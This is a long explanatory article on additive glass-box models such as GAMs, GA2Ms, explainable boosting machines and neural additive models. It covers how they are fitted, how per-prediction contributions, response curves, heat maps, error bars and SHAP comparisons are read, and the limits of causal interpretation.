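# Reading additive glass-box models: per-prediction contributions, feature response curves and the limits of causal interpretation

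## What is an additive glass-box model, and how is it fitted?

An additive glass-box model makes a prediction by adding up separate terms, each of which depends on one input feature or a pair of features. Each term can be plotted, as a graph for one feature or a heat map for two, so a reader can view the whole model as a set of plots. Statisticians developed the basic form in the 1980s. Machine-learning researchers later revived it, replacing the original smooth curves with decision trees or neural networks. The models have been used in hospital medicine, credit scoring and other fields where someone may have to justify a prediction. They work on tabular data, in which each case is a row of named quantities such as a patient's age or blood pressure.

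### From straight lines to curves

The simplest additive model is the linear one. With three features it reads

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the features, β₀ is a constant (the intercept) and each remaining β is a slope. A slope is easy to read but rigid. If x₁ is age, ten more years change the prediction by the same amount at 30 as at 70, whatever the data look like.

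Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each straight line by a curve whose shape comes from the data. The result is the generalized additive model, or GAM:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a case with the given features, p is the number of features, fⱼ is the term for feature j, and g is the link function, a fixed transformation of the expected outcome. The right-hand side is the case's score. A plot of fⱼ against xⱼ is the response curve of feature j (called a "shape function" in many papers), and the value of fⱼ for one case is that feature's contribution to the score.

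One of their examples used records of 306 women who had surgery for breast cancer. The outcome was survival for at least five years, and the features were age, year of operation and the number of cancerous armpit lymph nodes. A model with three straight lines removed 7% of the deviance, a measure of misfit, relative to a model with no features. A model with three curves removed 13% but used about four more effective parameters. The curve for lymph nodes closely followed a logarithm, so the score changed much more over the first few affected nodes than over later ones, a pattern that a straight line cannot show.

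A GAM still cannot let the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. If age matters only for patients with many affected nodes, a sum of separate curves will miss it. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for selected pairs and named the result GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over all features and the second over the selected pairs, with fᵢⱼ the term for features i and j together. A formula can combine two features without needing such a term. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so x₁ and x₃ do not interact. The product x₂x₃ cannot be written as a sum of a function of x₂ and a function of x₃, so these two features do interact.

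### The link function, log-odds and centring

For a numerical outcome such as a house price, g usually leaves its input unchanged, so the score is the prediction. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can take any value, so the curves are usually added on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p now stands for the probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 10% about −2.2. To turn a score back into a probability, the software applies the inverse of the link.

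The effect of a given change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting probability. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 90% only to 96%. Hastie and Tibshirani mention that the log-odds scale is convenient for medical work because the established risk in a population enters as an additive constant, so the curves describe what modifies that risk.

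The formulas above do not fix the vertical position of each curve. Adding 5 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 5 from every value of f₂ moves both plots but leaves all predictions the same. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard convention, which is to centre each term so that its values average zero over the training data. In a regression, the intercept then equals the average outcome, and a contribution is the amount a feature moves the prediction above or below that average. In a classifier, the intercept reflects the base rate on the log-odds scale but need not match it exactly, because averaging log-odds generally gives a different result from taking the log-odds of the average probability. Centring also allows a term to be deleted without shifting the average score. It fixes only the vertical position of each curve,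 and other ambiguities remain.

### Fitting with splines

Hastie and Tibshirani found the curves with a procedure called backfitting, which relies on the fact that any one curve would be easy to find if all the others were known. Subtracting the intercept and the known curves from the outcome leaves the partial residual, which depends only on the remaining feature, apart from noise. A smoother, meaning any method that draws a smooth line through a scatterplot, can then recover that feature's curve.

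Backfitting starts with every curve set to zero. It smooths the partial residual for feature 1 against feature 1 and replaces f₁ with the result, then does the same for feature 2 using the new f₁, and so on through all the features. It repeats this cycle until a full round no longer reduces the error. For a binary outcome, backfitting runs inside an outer loop. Each pass of the outer loop uses the current probabilities p to compute an adjusted outcome for each case, equal to the current score plus (y−p)/(p(1−p)), runs weighted backfitting on these values, and then updates the probabilities.

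The 1986 paper mostly used short local regression lines for smoothing. Splines, which are low-order polynomials joined smoothly, became the classic choice. Hastie and Tibshirani, in *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*, showed that with cubic splines the procedure amounts to maximizing the fit minus a penalty that grows with the wiggliness of the curves. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, proved that backfitting converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic splines. Lou and colleagues point out that a spline GAM can also be fitted without backfitting, because it reduces to a regression on a larger set of columns, which ordinary least squares can solve.

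### Fitting with boosted trees

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine (EBM) as part of an open-source software package. An EBM is a GAM or GA2M whose curves are sums of many tiny decision trees.

The software first sorts each continuous feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of training cases. InterpretML's reference page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* gives a default limit of 1,024 bins for single-feature terms and 64 for pairs. Training then begins with every term at zero. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current residuals, using only the first feature. By default the tree has two leaves, so it makes a single cut and assigns one value below it and another above. The algorithm multiplies the tree by a small learning rate (0.04 by default), adds it to the first feature's term, recomputes the residuals and moves to the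 second feature. After the last feature it returns to the first. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) puts the number of iterations as high as ten thousand. Because all the trees for one feature split only on that feature, they add up to a step function over its bins.

The turn-taking matters when features are correlated. If the algorithm fitted one feature completely before starting the next, it would attribute all the signal they share to the first. When it rotates through the features in very small steps, each receives part of that signal, and Nori and colleagues say that the order of the features then makes no difference. Most papers still describe only this round-robin method. Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, InterpretML has by default mixed in "greedy" steps, which favour the features that would improve the fit most, and some extra smoothing.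 Its developers warn that this may change the curves, so it is worth checking the software versions when comparing two published EBMs.

The software also uses bagging, which repeats the whole fit on different subsamples of the data and averages the resulting curves to make them more stable. The default number of repeats was 16 in the January 2025 release and has since dropped to 14, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. The error bars on the plots show the spread among the repeats. Fang and colleagues consider variance estimates from such resampling only heuristically justified. They change the boosting rule to average the trees instead of adding them, as an ordinary EBM does, and so obtain confidence intervals backed by a proof.

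Pairs are added after the single-feature terms are finished. With D features there are D(D−1)/2 possible pairs, too many to fit in full, so Lou and colleagues devised a quick ranking method called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature once, dividing the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each. It tries all positions of the two cuts and records the lowest remaining error. Pairs with the lowest error rank highest and get their own round of boosting. InterpretML's documented default keeps a number of pairs equal to 90% of the number of features, so a model with 20 features would keep 18 of the 190 possible pairs. Correlated features can distort the ranking. In the example with the logarithm, if x₁ closely tracks x₃, then x₁ and x₂ may look like an interacting pair although the true pair is x₂ and x₃.

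A finished EBM has no further use for its trees. It stores one number per bin, and to predict it looks up one number for each term, adds them to the intercept and inverts the link. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* works through a deliberately overfitted toy model with three training cases: Peru with the value 7 and outcome 450, Fiji with 8 and 550, and Peru with 9 and 350. The intercept is 450, the average outcome, and the rest of the model is this table:

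| Term | Bin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Fiji | +84.55 |
| Country | Peru | −42.28 |
| Number | below 7.5 | +42.28 |
| Number | from 7.5 to below 8.5 | +15.45 |
| Number | 8.5 and above | −57.72 |

For Fiji with 8, the sum is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550. For Fiji with 9, a combination absent from the training data, it is 450 + 84.55 − 57.72 = 476.83. Because the contributions are centred, those for one Fiji and two Perus add up to zero, apart from rounding. One limitation is that a value of 9,000 falls into the same bin as 9 and gets the same −57.72.

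### Fitting with neural networks

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) describes the neural additive model (NAM), which gives each feature its own small neural network. Each network takes one number and returns one number, and the model adds these outputs to an intercept. Unlike the two methods above, which work on one feature at a time, the training algorithm computes the error of the summed prediction and adjusts the weights of all the networks at once by gradient descent. Each curve is centred afterwards by subtracting its mean.

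Ordinary networks fit sharp jumps poorly. When trained to overfit an artificial dataset with a jagged target, standard units still produced a fairly smooth curve. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a unit that computes f(e^w(x − b)), where x is the input, w and b are trainable numbers and f is the unit's activation function. Because w is in an exponent, a small change in it can make the slope very steep. This flexibility also makes overfitting more likely, and the researchers call strong regularization crucial.

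Pair terms need a lot of computing resources in this design, because a NAM with all pairs needs an additional network for each pair. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) could not run such a model on more than about a hundred features without first selecting among them.

The fitting method affects the shape of the curves. Splines bend gradually and can smooth over a real jump, an EBM produces steps even where the true relationship is smooth, and a NAM can do either, depending on its units. NAMs and EBMs are similarly accurate. On a standard dataset of Californian house prices, Agarwal and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.728 for linear regression, 0.562 for the NAM and 0.557 for the EBM. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method without the additive restriction, reached 0.532, and an unrestricted neural network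 reached 0.492. On that dataset, the NAM and EBM closed most of the gap between linear regression and the unrestricted models.

### What "glass-box" means

Nori and colleagues use "glassbox" for models built to be understood directly, and contrast them with techniques for explaining a black box after the fact. One such technique, LIME, fits a simple second model that imitates the black box near a single prediction, and the imitation can be wrong. An additive model doesn't need an imitation because its graphs show the functions it adds up. An EBM's plots show the values in its lookup tables, and Agarwal and colleagues call the graphs of a NAM "an exact description" of how it computes a prediction. The reader also doesn't need a rule such as the Shapley value, which divides up the output of models that are not sums.

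This claim is only about fidelity to the model, which is narrower than the word suggests. The curves need not be simple. A model with 20 features and 18 pairs has 38 plots, some with hundreds of steps. The curves need not be unique either, and Hastie and Tibshirani warned in 1986 that dependence among features can allow several sets of curves for the same fitted surface. A curve also need not make sense to an expert, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) says of GA2M explanations in general. Finally, a curve shows how the score varies with a feature's value in the data, not what would happen if somebody changed that value.

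The global view of such a model is the full set of response curves and heat maps, which show what each term would add to the score at any value of its features. The local view is the list of contributions for one case, which add up, together with the intercept, to that case's score.

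## How is the breakdown of a single prediction read?

Suppose a hospital has an additive model that predicts whether a patient will return within a month of going home. The model and the patient here are invented. The model has four one-feature terms and one pair term, for age with blood pressure. The patient is 74, smokes and has three earlier admissions. The software looks up each term at the patient's values and adds the results to the intercept:

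score = −2.0 + 0.8 (age) − 0.3 (blood pressure) + 1.1 (prior admissions) + 0.2 (smoking) + 0.1 (age with blood pressure) = −0.1

The score is in log-odds, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^0.1), or 47.5%.

Nori and colleagues point out that, because the contributions add up, software can sort them to show which affected a given prediction most. The usual display is a bar chart with the longest bars first. In the chart below, each block stands for 0.1 and the intercept has its own row at the top.

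```
Intercept                −2.0  ████████████████████|
Prior admissions         +1.1                      |███████████
Age                      +0.8                      |████████
Blood pressure           −0.3                   ███|
Smoking                  +0.2                      |██
Age with blood pressure  +0.1                      |█
```

InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* shows the two lines of code that produce such charts for a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

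A bar to the right raises the score and a bar to the left lowers it. A higher score can be good or bad, depending on the outcome the model predicts. Here it means a higher risk of returning to hospital, but in a credit model that predicts repayment it would favour the applicant. The order of the bars applies only to this patient, and ranking features for the whole model requires averaging over many cases. If a display leaves out the shortest bars, the visible ones will not add up to the score.

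Positive and negative bars can also offset each other. This patient's positive bars total +2.2 and the only negative bar is −0.3, so together the features raise the score by 1.9 from the intercept, to −0.1. Another patient could have the same score, and therefore the same predicted risk, for quite different reasons, with positive bars totaling +4.0 and negative bars totaling −2.1.

Pair terms need the same attention as single-feature terms. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) work through a hypothetical case in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. The intercept is zero, one feature contributes −0.36, a second contributes +0.13 and their pair contributes +0.25. These add up to +0.02, which gives a probability of 50.5% (the paper prints the sum as −0.02, a sign error). Without the pair term, the probability would be about 44%.

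When a model turns its probability into a yes-or-no answer at 50%, the cutoff is a score of zero, and the invented patient's score is just below it. The longest bar doesn't necessarily determine the answer. The patient would still be below the cutoff without the bar for prior admissions, but removing the short bar for blood pressure would raise the score to +0.2 and change the answer.

### Log-odds and percentage points

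The contributions add up in log-odds, but odds are easier to understand. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Adding x to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^x. The bar for prior admissions therefore multiplies the odds by e^1.1, or about 3.0. The bar for age multiplies them by 2.2 and the bar for blood pressure by 0.74.

The factor of three is the same for every patient with three prior admissions. The number of percentage points it adds is not:

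| Score without the +1.1 | Score with it | Probability without | Probability with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.1 | −2.0 | 4.3% | 11.9% | 7.6 |
| −1.2 | −0.1 | 23.1% | 47.5% | 24.4 |
| +2.0 | +3.1 | 88.1% | 95.7% | 7.6 |

The invented patient is in the middle row. For the low-risk patient in the first row, the same history adds less than 8 percentage points. Tripling the odds roughly triples the probability only when the probability is small. In the first row the probability grows by a factor of about 2.8, while in the middle row it only doubles.

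A chart can't avoid the problem by showing percentage points directly, because the number of points credited to a feature depends on when the software adds it. Starting from the intercept alone, at 11.9%, prior admissions raise the probability to 28.9%, a gain of 17 points. If the software adds them last, the gain is 24 points. Neither figure is more correct. In log-odds, their contribution is +1.1 in any order.

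An intercept of −2.0 converts to a probability of 11.9%. This is the predicted risk for a case with an average score, which readers may mistake for the average risk in the training data. For example, two patients with scores of −4 and 0 have an average score of −2, which converts to 11.9%, but their probabilities are 1.8% and 50%, which average 25.9%. When an outcome is fairly rare, most scores lie below zero, where each equal increase in the score raises the probability by more than the last. The average predicted probability is then higher than the probability converted from the intercept.

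According to Hsiao and colleagues, boosting in an EBM starts from the log-odds of the proportion of positive cases, so at that stage the intercept converts into the base rate. But centring the terms after training turns the intercept into the average score.

### The reference point

Each bar shows a contribution relative to a reference point. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that split the predictions of black-box models into parts, and note that every method needs a reference point, whether or not its users state it. Common choices are a row of zeros, the average of each feature, or cases drawn from the training data. In a glass-box model, the centring convention means that each contribution is measured from the average of that term over the training cases.

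Suppose that in the invented model each prior admission raises the score by 0.5 and that the average training patient has had 0.8 of them. The patient with three gets a contribution of 0.5 × (3 − 0.8) = +1.1. If a heart clinic adopts the model and centres this term on its own patients, who have had four admissions on average, the same patient's contribution becomes 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5. Its bar, previously the longest on the right, is now on the left. The intercept rises by 1.6 to −0.4, so the score is still −0.1 and the risk is still 47.5%.

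Every further admission raises the model's score, so it would be wrong to read that bar as "prior admissions protect this patient". The bar is negative because most of the clinic's patients have had more admissions. A harmful value can therefore get a negative contribution when worse values are common. For the same reason, a bar close to zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, since the term may be near its average at this patient's value.

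The zero line is the average height of the curve, which can differ from its height at the average value, so "the average patient" is a convenient but slightly loose description of the reference. If both very low and very high blood pressure raise the score, the curve is U-shaped, and a patient with exactly average pressure is near the bottom of it and gets a negative contribution.

Bars from two hospitals' models are therefore hard to compare, even if the underlying curves have the same shape. Comparing two patients within one model is safer. Under either hospital's centring, a patient with three admissions scores 1.5 higher on this term than a patient with none.

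### What happens when an input changes

Such differences support an exact claim. If someone replaces the value x of one feature by x′ in the model's input, and leaves all other entries alone, the score changes by

f(x′) − f(x)

plus the change in every pair term that contains the feature. This follows directly from the sum, since all other terms stay as they were.

Setting the invented patient's prior admissions from three to zero moves that term from +1.1 to −0.4. The score drops by 1.5 to −1.6, and the probability falls from 47.5% to 16.8%. The bar chart alone does not give this answer, because the bar's length of 1.1 is the drop from moving the term to its average, which here corresponds to 0.8 admissions. To find the term's new value, f(x′), the reader needs the response curve.

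Age also appears in a pair term, so a change in age has to be read from both the age curve and the heat map. Suppose the age curve is at +0.2 at age 60, and the heat map gives −0.05 for that age and this patient's blood pressure. The age term then falls by 0.6 and the pair term by 0.15, which brings the score to −0.85 and the probability to 29.9%. At a different blood pressure, the same change in age could change the score by a different amount.

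*GAM Coach* (Wang, Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) uses this arithmetic in a tool for rejected loan applicants. The software first computes how much the score would change if the applicant's value moved to each bin of each feature, including the effect on pair terms. When both features of a pair change, their separate effects on the pair term generally don't add up to the correct total, so the software stores a correction for each combination. A solver then looks for the smallest set of changes that turns a rejection into an approval. Because the score changes are exact, the solver can guarantee that its answer is the best one for the chosen measure of distance. On 378 rejected applications from a lending dataset, the tool changed 2.2 features on average, while a general-purpose genetic algorithm changed 10.3.

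The exact claim concerns an entry in the model's input. A person's real risk may not change with that entry, because that depends on causes the sum does not describe, so a bar may not be usable as advice. Even for inputs, the claim needs some care when two columns record related facts. If the model also had a column for "any admission in the past year", setting the number of admissions to zero while leaving that column at "yes" would describe a patient who cannot exist, although the arithmetic would still be correct.

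### Relation to Shapley values

Many readers will have seen similar bar charts for models that are not additive. Most of these come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among the players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the amount to divide.

SHAP needs a definition of the model's prediction when only some features are known. One option is to keep the known features at the patient's values, fill in the others with values drawn from background data, and average the predictions over many draws. This average is v(S), where S is the set of known features. If the features become known one at a time, adding feature i to S changes the average by v(S with i) − v(S). The Shapley value of feature i is the mean of this change over all possible orders of the features.

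For a model without pair terms, the calculation collapses. The average prediction is

v(S) = intercept + the sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over known features + the sum of the average of fⱼ over unknown features

When feature i becomes known, its own term changes from its background average to fᵢ(xᵢ), and nothing else moves. The change is

fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

in every order, so the mean over all orders is the same number. If the background is the training data on which the model centred its terms, the average of fᵢ is zero and the SHAP value equals the contribution.

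With a pair term h, the order does matter. Suppose that the background values of the two features are drawn independently, and that h averages to zero when one feature is fixed at any value and the other varies over the background. Then revealing one feature leaves the average of h at zero, and revealing the other adds the whole value h(x₁, x₂). Each feature is revealed second in half of the orders, so each gets half of that value. The invented patient's SHAP values would be +1.1 for prior admissions, +0.85 for age, −0.25 for blood pressure and +0.2 for smoking. They add up to 1.9, the distance from the intercept to the score.

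Ordinary centring doesn't guarantee this condition, because it only sets the overall average of a pair term to zero. Suppose the age-with-blood-pressure term averages +0.06 over all blood pressures at this patient's age, and −0.02 over all ages at this patient's blood pressure. Age then receives 0.09 of the 0.1 and blood pressure only 0.01. Some models meet the condition by construction. *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) derives Shapley values for regressions with two-way interactions and centres the features first, so the product of two features averages to zero whenever one of them is held fixed.

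Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved the general result that SHAP values of this kind recover the terms of a GAM without interactions, even if the features depend arbitrarily on each other. An extended version that also assigns values to pairs of features recovers a GA2M. They checked the simpler case in practice by training a GAM on census data about travel and applying Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the response curve, which had many steps.

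They also showed that readers cannot tell from a list of ordinary SHAP values whether a value came from the feature alone or from its interactions with others, because the rule divides every interaction evenly among the features involved. A feature can even receive a value of zero because two of its interactions cancel. The additive chart shows each pair term as a separate bar, so the invented patient's +0.1 stays visible.

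The match depends on how SHAP fills in the unknown features. A second definition, conditional SHAP, draws them from cases that resemble the patient on the known features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg give a small example of the difference. The model is x₁ + x₂, both features average zero with a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Conditional SHAP gives the first feature

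(1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂

instead of x₁. With ρ = 0.8, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first feature gets 1.4 and the second −0.4, although the model added exactly nothing for the second. The conditional version gives credit for what one feature reveals about another, which an additive breakdown doesn't do.

The match also holds only for the score. The order in which features are added matters on the probability scale, as it did for the 17 and 24 points above, and it also matters for a yes-or-no answer. A feature changes that answer only when it pushes the sum across the threshold, and whether it does depends on all the other features. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that this makes SHAP values much harder to compute. If every feature has a short fixed list of possible values, a computer can efficiently find the SHAP values of a GAM's numerical output. For the class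 label, the problem belongs to a family of counting problems with no known efficient general method, although limiting the precision of the model's weights makes it manageable again.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, turn the relation around and use a GAM to judge SHAP. They prefer the conditional version, because filling in values without regard to the known features can create cases that never occur in the data. Their proposal is to train a GAM on the same dataset as the black box. If the GAM matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it falls well short, the black box probably relies on interactions that SHAP values blur. They tried this on three tasks:

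| Task and measure | Neural network | GAM without interactions | Best additive model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, normalized squared error (lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bicycles, the interaction between the hour and whether it was a working day accounted for most of what was missing. For trees, altitude and soil type carry overlapping information. For the photographs, even additive models that used blocks of neighbouring image patches fell far short, and Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies what the network does.

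The test is better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out. A weak GAM may just be badly trained, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge. A strong GAM doesn't settle the matter either, because two equally accurate models can compute different functions. Checking whether the GAM reproduces the black box's predictions is therefore more informative than comparing accuracy. Enouen and Liu also prove that when features are correlated, conditional SHAP faithfully represents only some of the functions a GAM can represent. For example, a GAM fits the model x₁ + x₂ perfectly, so the model passes the test, but conditional SHAP still assigns −0.4 to a feature that contributed nothing. When a GAM does match the black box, there is also less reason to explain the black box at all. On the bicycle data, Enouen and Liu see support for training an interpretable model instead.

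## How is a feature response curve read, and what does an importance ranking add?

A bar in one patient's chart is a single point on a feature's response curve, and the full curve shows what the bar would be at any other value of that feature. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) go through one such curve in detail in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained a GA2M on the records of 9,847 adults to predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die, which happened to about 11% of the patients in the dataset. The model has 46 one-feature terms and 10 pair terms. Its age curve shows ages from 18 to 106 on the horizontal axis and the contribution to the score, in log-odds, on the vertical axis.

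### Height, slope and zero

The vertical scale is the first thing to read, because a plot can stretch any curve to fill its frame. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the age curve runs from −0.27 to about +0.35. In their hospital readmission model, it reaches only +0.03 in old age. A contribution of +0.35 raises the odds by 42%, while +0.03 raises them by 3%. But they plot the readmission curve on an axis from −0.06 to +0.06, so at first glance age seems to matter as much there as for pneumonia. Their overview of the pneumonia model prevents this mistake by plotting all the one-feature curves on the same vertical axis.

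The horizontal scale can also mislead. In the readmission model, babies up to two months old get −0.04, a larger effect than old age has. On a 100-year axis, those two months take up less than 0.2% of the width. Caruana and colleagues show the first two years of life in a separate plot.

The pneumonia curve crosses zero at about age 70. This is the age at which a patient gets the average contribution in a dataset where most patients are between 60 and 90, and it has no medical meaning of its own. If the data held many more patients in their thirties, centring the same curve would move the crossing to a younger age. The differences between points on the curve would not change, so they are what a reader can use:

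| Age | Contribution | Odds compared with a patient under 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.00 | 1.3 times |
| 82 | +0.20 | 1.6 times |
| 86 | +0.35 | 1.9 times |

These factors leave out the pair terms. The model has heat maps for age with cancer and for age with breathing rate, so a full comparison of two ages also depends on cancer and breathing rate.

The slope gives the change per year. From 70 to 82 the curve climbs by about 0.017 a year, and from 82 to 86 it climbs at more than twice that rate. Below 50 it is almost flat, which suggests to Caruana and colleagues that the trees rarely found useful splits there. The risk may be constant at those ages, or there may be too few young patients to reveal a change.

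A curve can also be flat over a range that contains no data. The model's curve for heart rate barely changes between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but no patient has a recorded value in that range, because the dataset codes normal rates as zero.

### Steps and the data beneath them

The age curve jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. A step is weak evidence of a sudden change in risk, because a model built from trees represents even a smooth rise as a series of steps. In an EBM, the steps are narrower where there are more data. With 10,000 cases and the default limit on bins, each bin would contain about ten cases. A step much taller than those around it is more interesting, and the next check is how many cases lie on either side of it.

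Caruana and colleagues found that splines, which smooth away the steps in the curves, followed the main trends but missed some of the detail and gave less accurate predictions. When they replaced each continuous feature with ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as 18–39 and 40–54 for age, the model's AUC fell by about 0.01. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The full model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, which used the experts' ranges. Most of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression may therefore come from choosing its own steps.

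A plot under the age curve shows how many patients there are at each age. Very few are 95 or older, so the apparent drop in risk above 100 depends on a handful of people, and Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting. Curves are usually less reliable at both ends because there are few data points there.

Hsiao and colleagues found a clearer case in their model of lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes wet ground slide sideways. Their data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the ground spread at 42% of them. The curve for groundwater depth mostly falls as the water gets deeper, as engineers would expect. But the contribution is negative where the water is less than 0.7 metres down, where the danger should be greatest. Only 21 training sites have water that shallow, and the ground spread at two of them, compared with about nine at the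 overall rate. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that another factor, such as soil type, protected these sites and that the model, which has no feature for it, attributed the effect to shallow water.

### Reading a heat map

A pair term is drawn as a heat map with one feature on each axis. Colour, rather than height, shows how much the pair adds to the two single-feature contributions. In the pneumonia model's heat map for age and cancer, the values rise with age for patients without cancer. For patients with cancer, they are highest among the youngest and fall with age. Caruana and colleagues say this is probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. If the values had followed the same pattern in both groups, only higher in one, the model could have used two single-feature curves instead of a pair term.

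The total risk may be highest somewhere other than the brightest spot on the map. A young patient with cancer also gets −0.27 from the age curve and a positive amount from the cancer term, and only the sum of these and the map's value describes the patient. The colour legend is also worth checking, because the heat maps in the pneumonia overview, unlike the curves, each have their own scale. One goes up to about 0.15 and another to about 0.6, so the same shade can stand for four times as much on the second map.

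A heat map has less data per cell than a curve has per bin. With 64 bins per feature, a heat map has 4,096 cells, so 10,000 cases would average about 2.4 per cell. Real cases cluster, which leaves many cells empty, but the software colours them anyway. In the Christchurch model, the corner with the strongest shaking and shallow groundwater should be the most dangerous combination, but its contribution is −0.7. That corner contains 35 cases, and the ground spread in two of them.

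The Christchurch model has five features and includes all ten possible pairs, so each feature appears in one curve and four heat maps. A feature's full effect on a site's score includes the values from its curve and all four heat maps. The curve for shaking strength becomes strongly negative above 0.51 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). Read alone, this would suggest that stronger shaking protects the ground.

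### Error bars and confidence intervals

Caruana and colleagues computed the error bars on the pneumonia curves by training the model 100 times on resampled data, which gave 100 slightly different heights at each age. Each bar extends one standard deviation of those heights above and below the curve. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 100 would give the standard error of the average, and bars one-tenth as long. They chose the longer bars because this kind of resampling is known to underestimate the variance of complex models, and they still call them "pseudo-errorbars".

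The error bars help readers judge whether the jumps are real. They are fairly tight between 65 and 70, so the jump at 67 may be real. They are wider from 86 upwards, where Caruana and colleagues say the jump could be an artifact and suggest checking whether it reappears in another sample. From 90 to 106, they are wide enough that the risk could be constant.

One standard deviation on each side covers about two-thirds of a bell-shaped spread, so these bars are narrower than 95% intervals. Each bar describes the height at one age. Heights at neighbouring ages can rise and fall together from one fit to the next, so overlapping bars don't show that a step between them is unreliable. Every repeat draws on the same dataset, so the bars don't reflect flaws that all the repeats share. Refitting the Christchurch model many times would vary the depth of the dip at shallow groundwater, but the model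 would still lack soil type. The bars also don't show how far a different, equally accurate model might depart from the curve.

Fang and colleagues derived their formal intervals, which are meant to show how much a curve would change with a new dataset, by averaging the trees instead of adding them. In round b, with learning rate λ, their method computes

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

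Over many rounds, the height of the curve at any feature value converges to a weighted sum of the training outcomes. When there are many outcomes, their random errors combine into an approximately normal error in the curve's height, with a standard deviation equal to the noise level times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side. Averaging shrinks the curves, so one version of the method scales them back up. Another version avoids the shrinkage by ignoring a feature's own earlier trees when it computes the residuals for that feature.

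They tested the second version on artificial data with 1,000 cases, where the true answer is known, and compared it with an ordinary EBM refitted on 250 resamples. Coverage in this table is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the truth:

| Number of features | Resampled EBM: coverage | Resampled EBM: width | Modified EBM: coverage | Modified EBM: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.0% | 0.39 | 95.1% | 2.61 |
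| 10 | 37.3% | 0.55 | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| 15 | 45.3% | 0.68 | 94.5% | 3.52 |
| 20 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 94.8% | 3.90 |

The resampled intervals were far too narrow. The modified model's intervals were wider, but partly because its predictions were worse. With 20 features, its typical error was 1.00, against 0.58 for the ordinary EBM. The coverage figures are for the model's whole prediction. For individual curves, Fang and colleagues report good coverage on one artificial function with four features.

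The method does not yet apply to a model like the pneumonia one, because it requires a numerical outcome with a constant noise level and has no pair terms. The proof also assumes that the true curves have no jumps, although one of the artificial curves in the test had one. For an ordinary EBM, the results support Caruana and colleagues' caution, and it seems safest to treat the error bars as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

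### Ranking the terms

The pneumonia model has 56 plots and the readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues recommend showing experts a small model in the order they are used to, and sorting the terms by importance once there are too many to examine. The usual measure of global importance is the average size of a term's contributions, ignoring their sign:

importance of feature j = (1/N) × Σ |fⱼ(xₙⱼ)|

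Here N is the number of cases and xₙⱼ is the value of feature j for case n. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe an alternative that uses the variance of the contributions:

variance of feature j = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ fⱼ(xₙⱼ)²

Both formulas assume centred terms. Squaring gives extra weight to large contributions. If the features are independent and the model has no pair terms, the variances add up to the variance of the score, so each feature can be given a share of the total. With correlated features the shares no longer add up. A third option is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the curve, which InterpretML's *Group Importances* documents as min_max.

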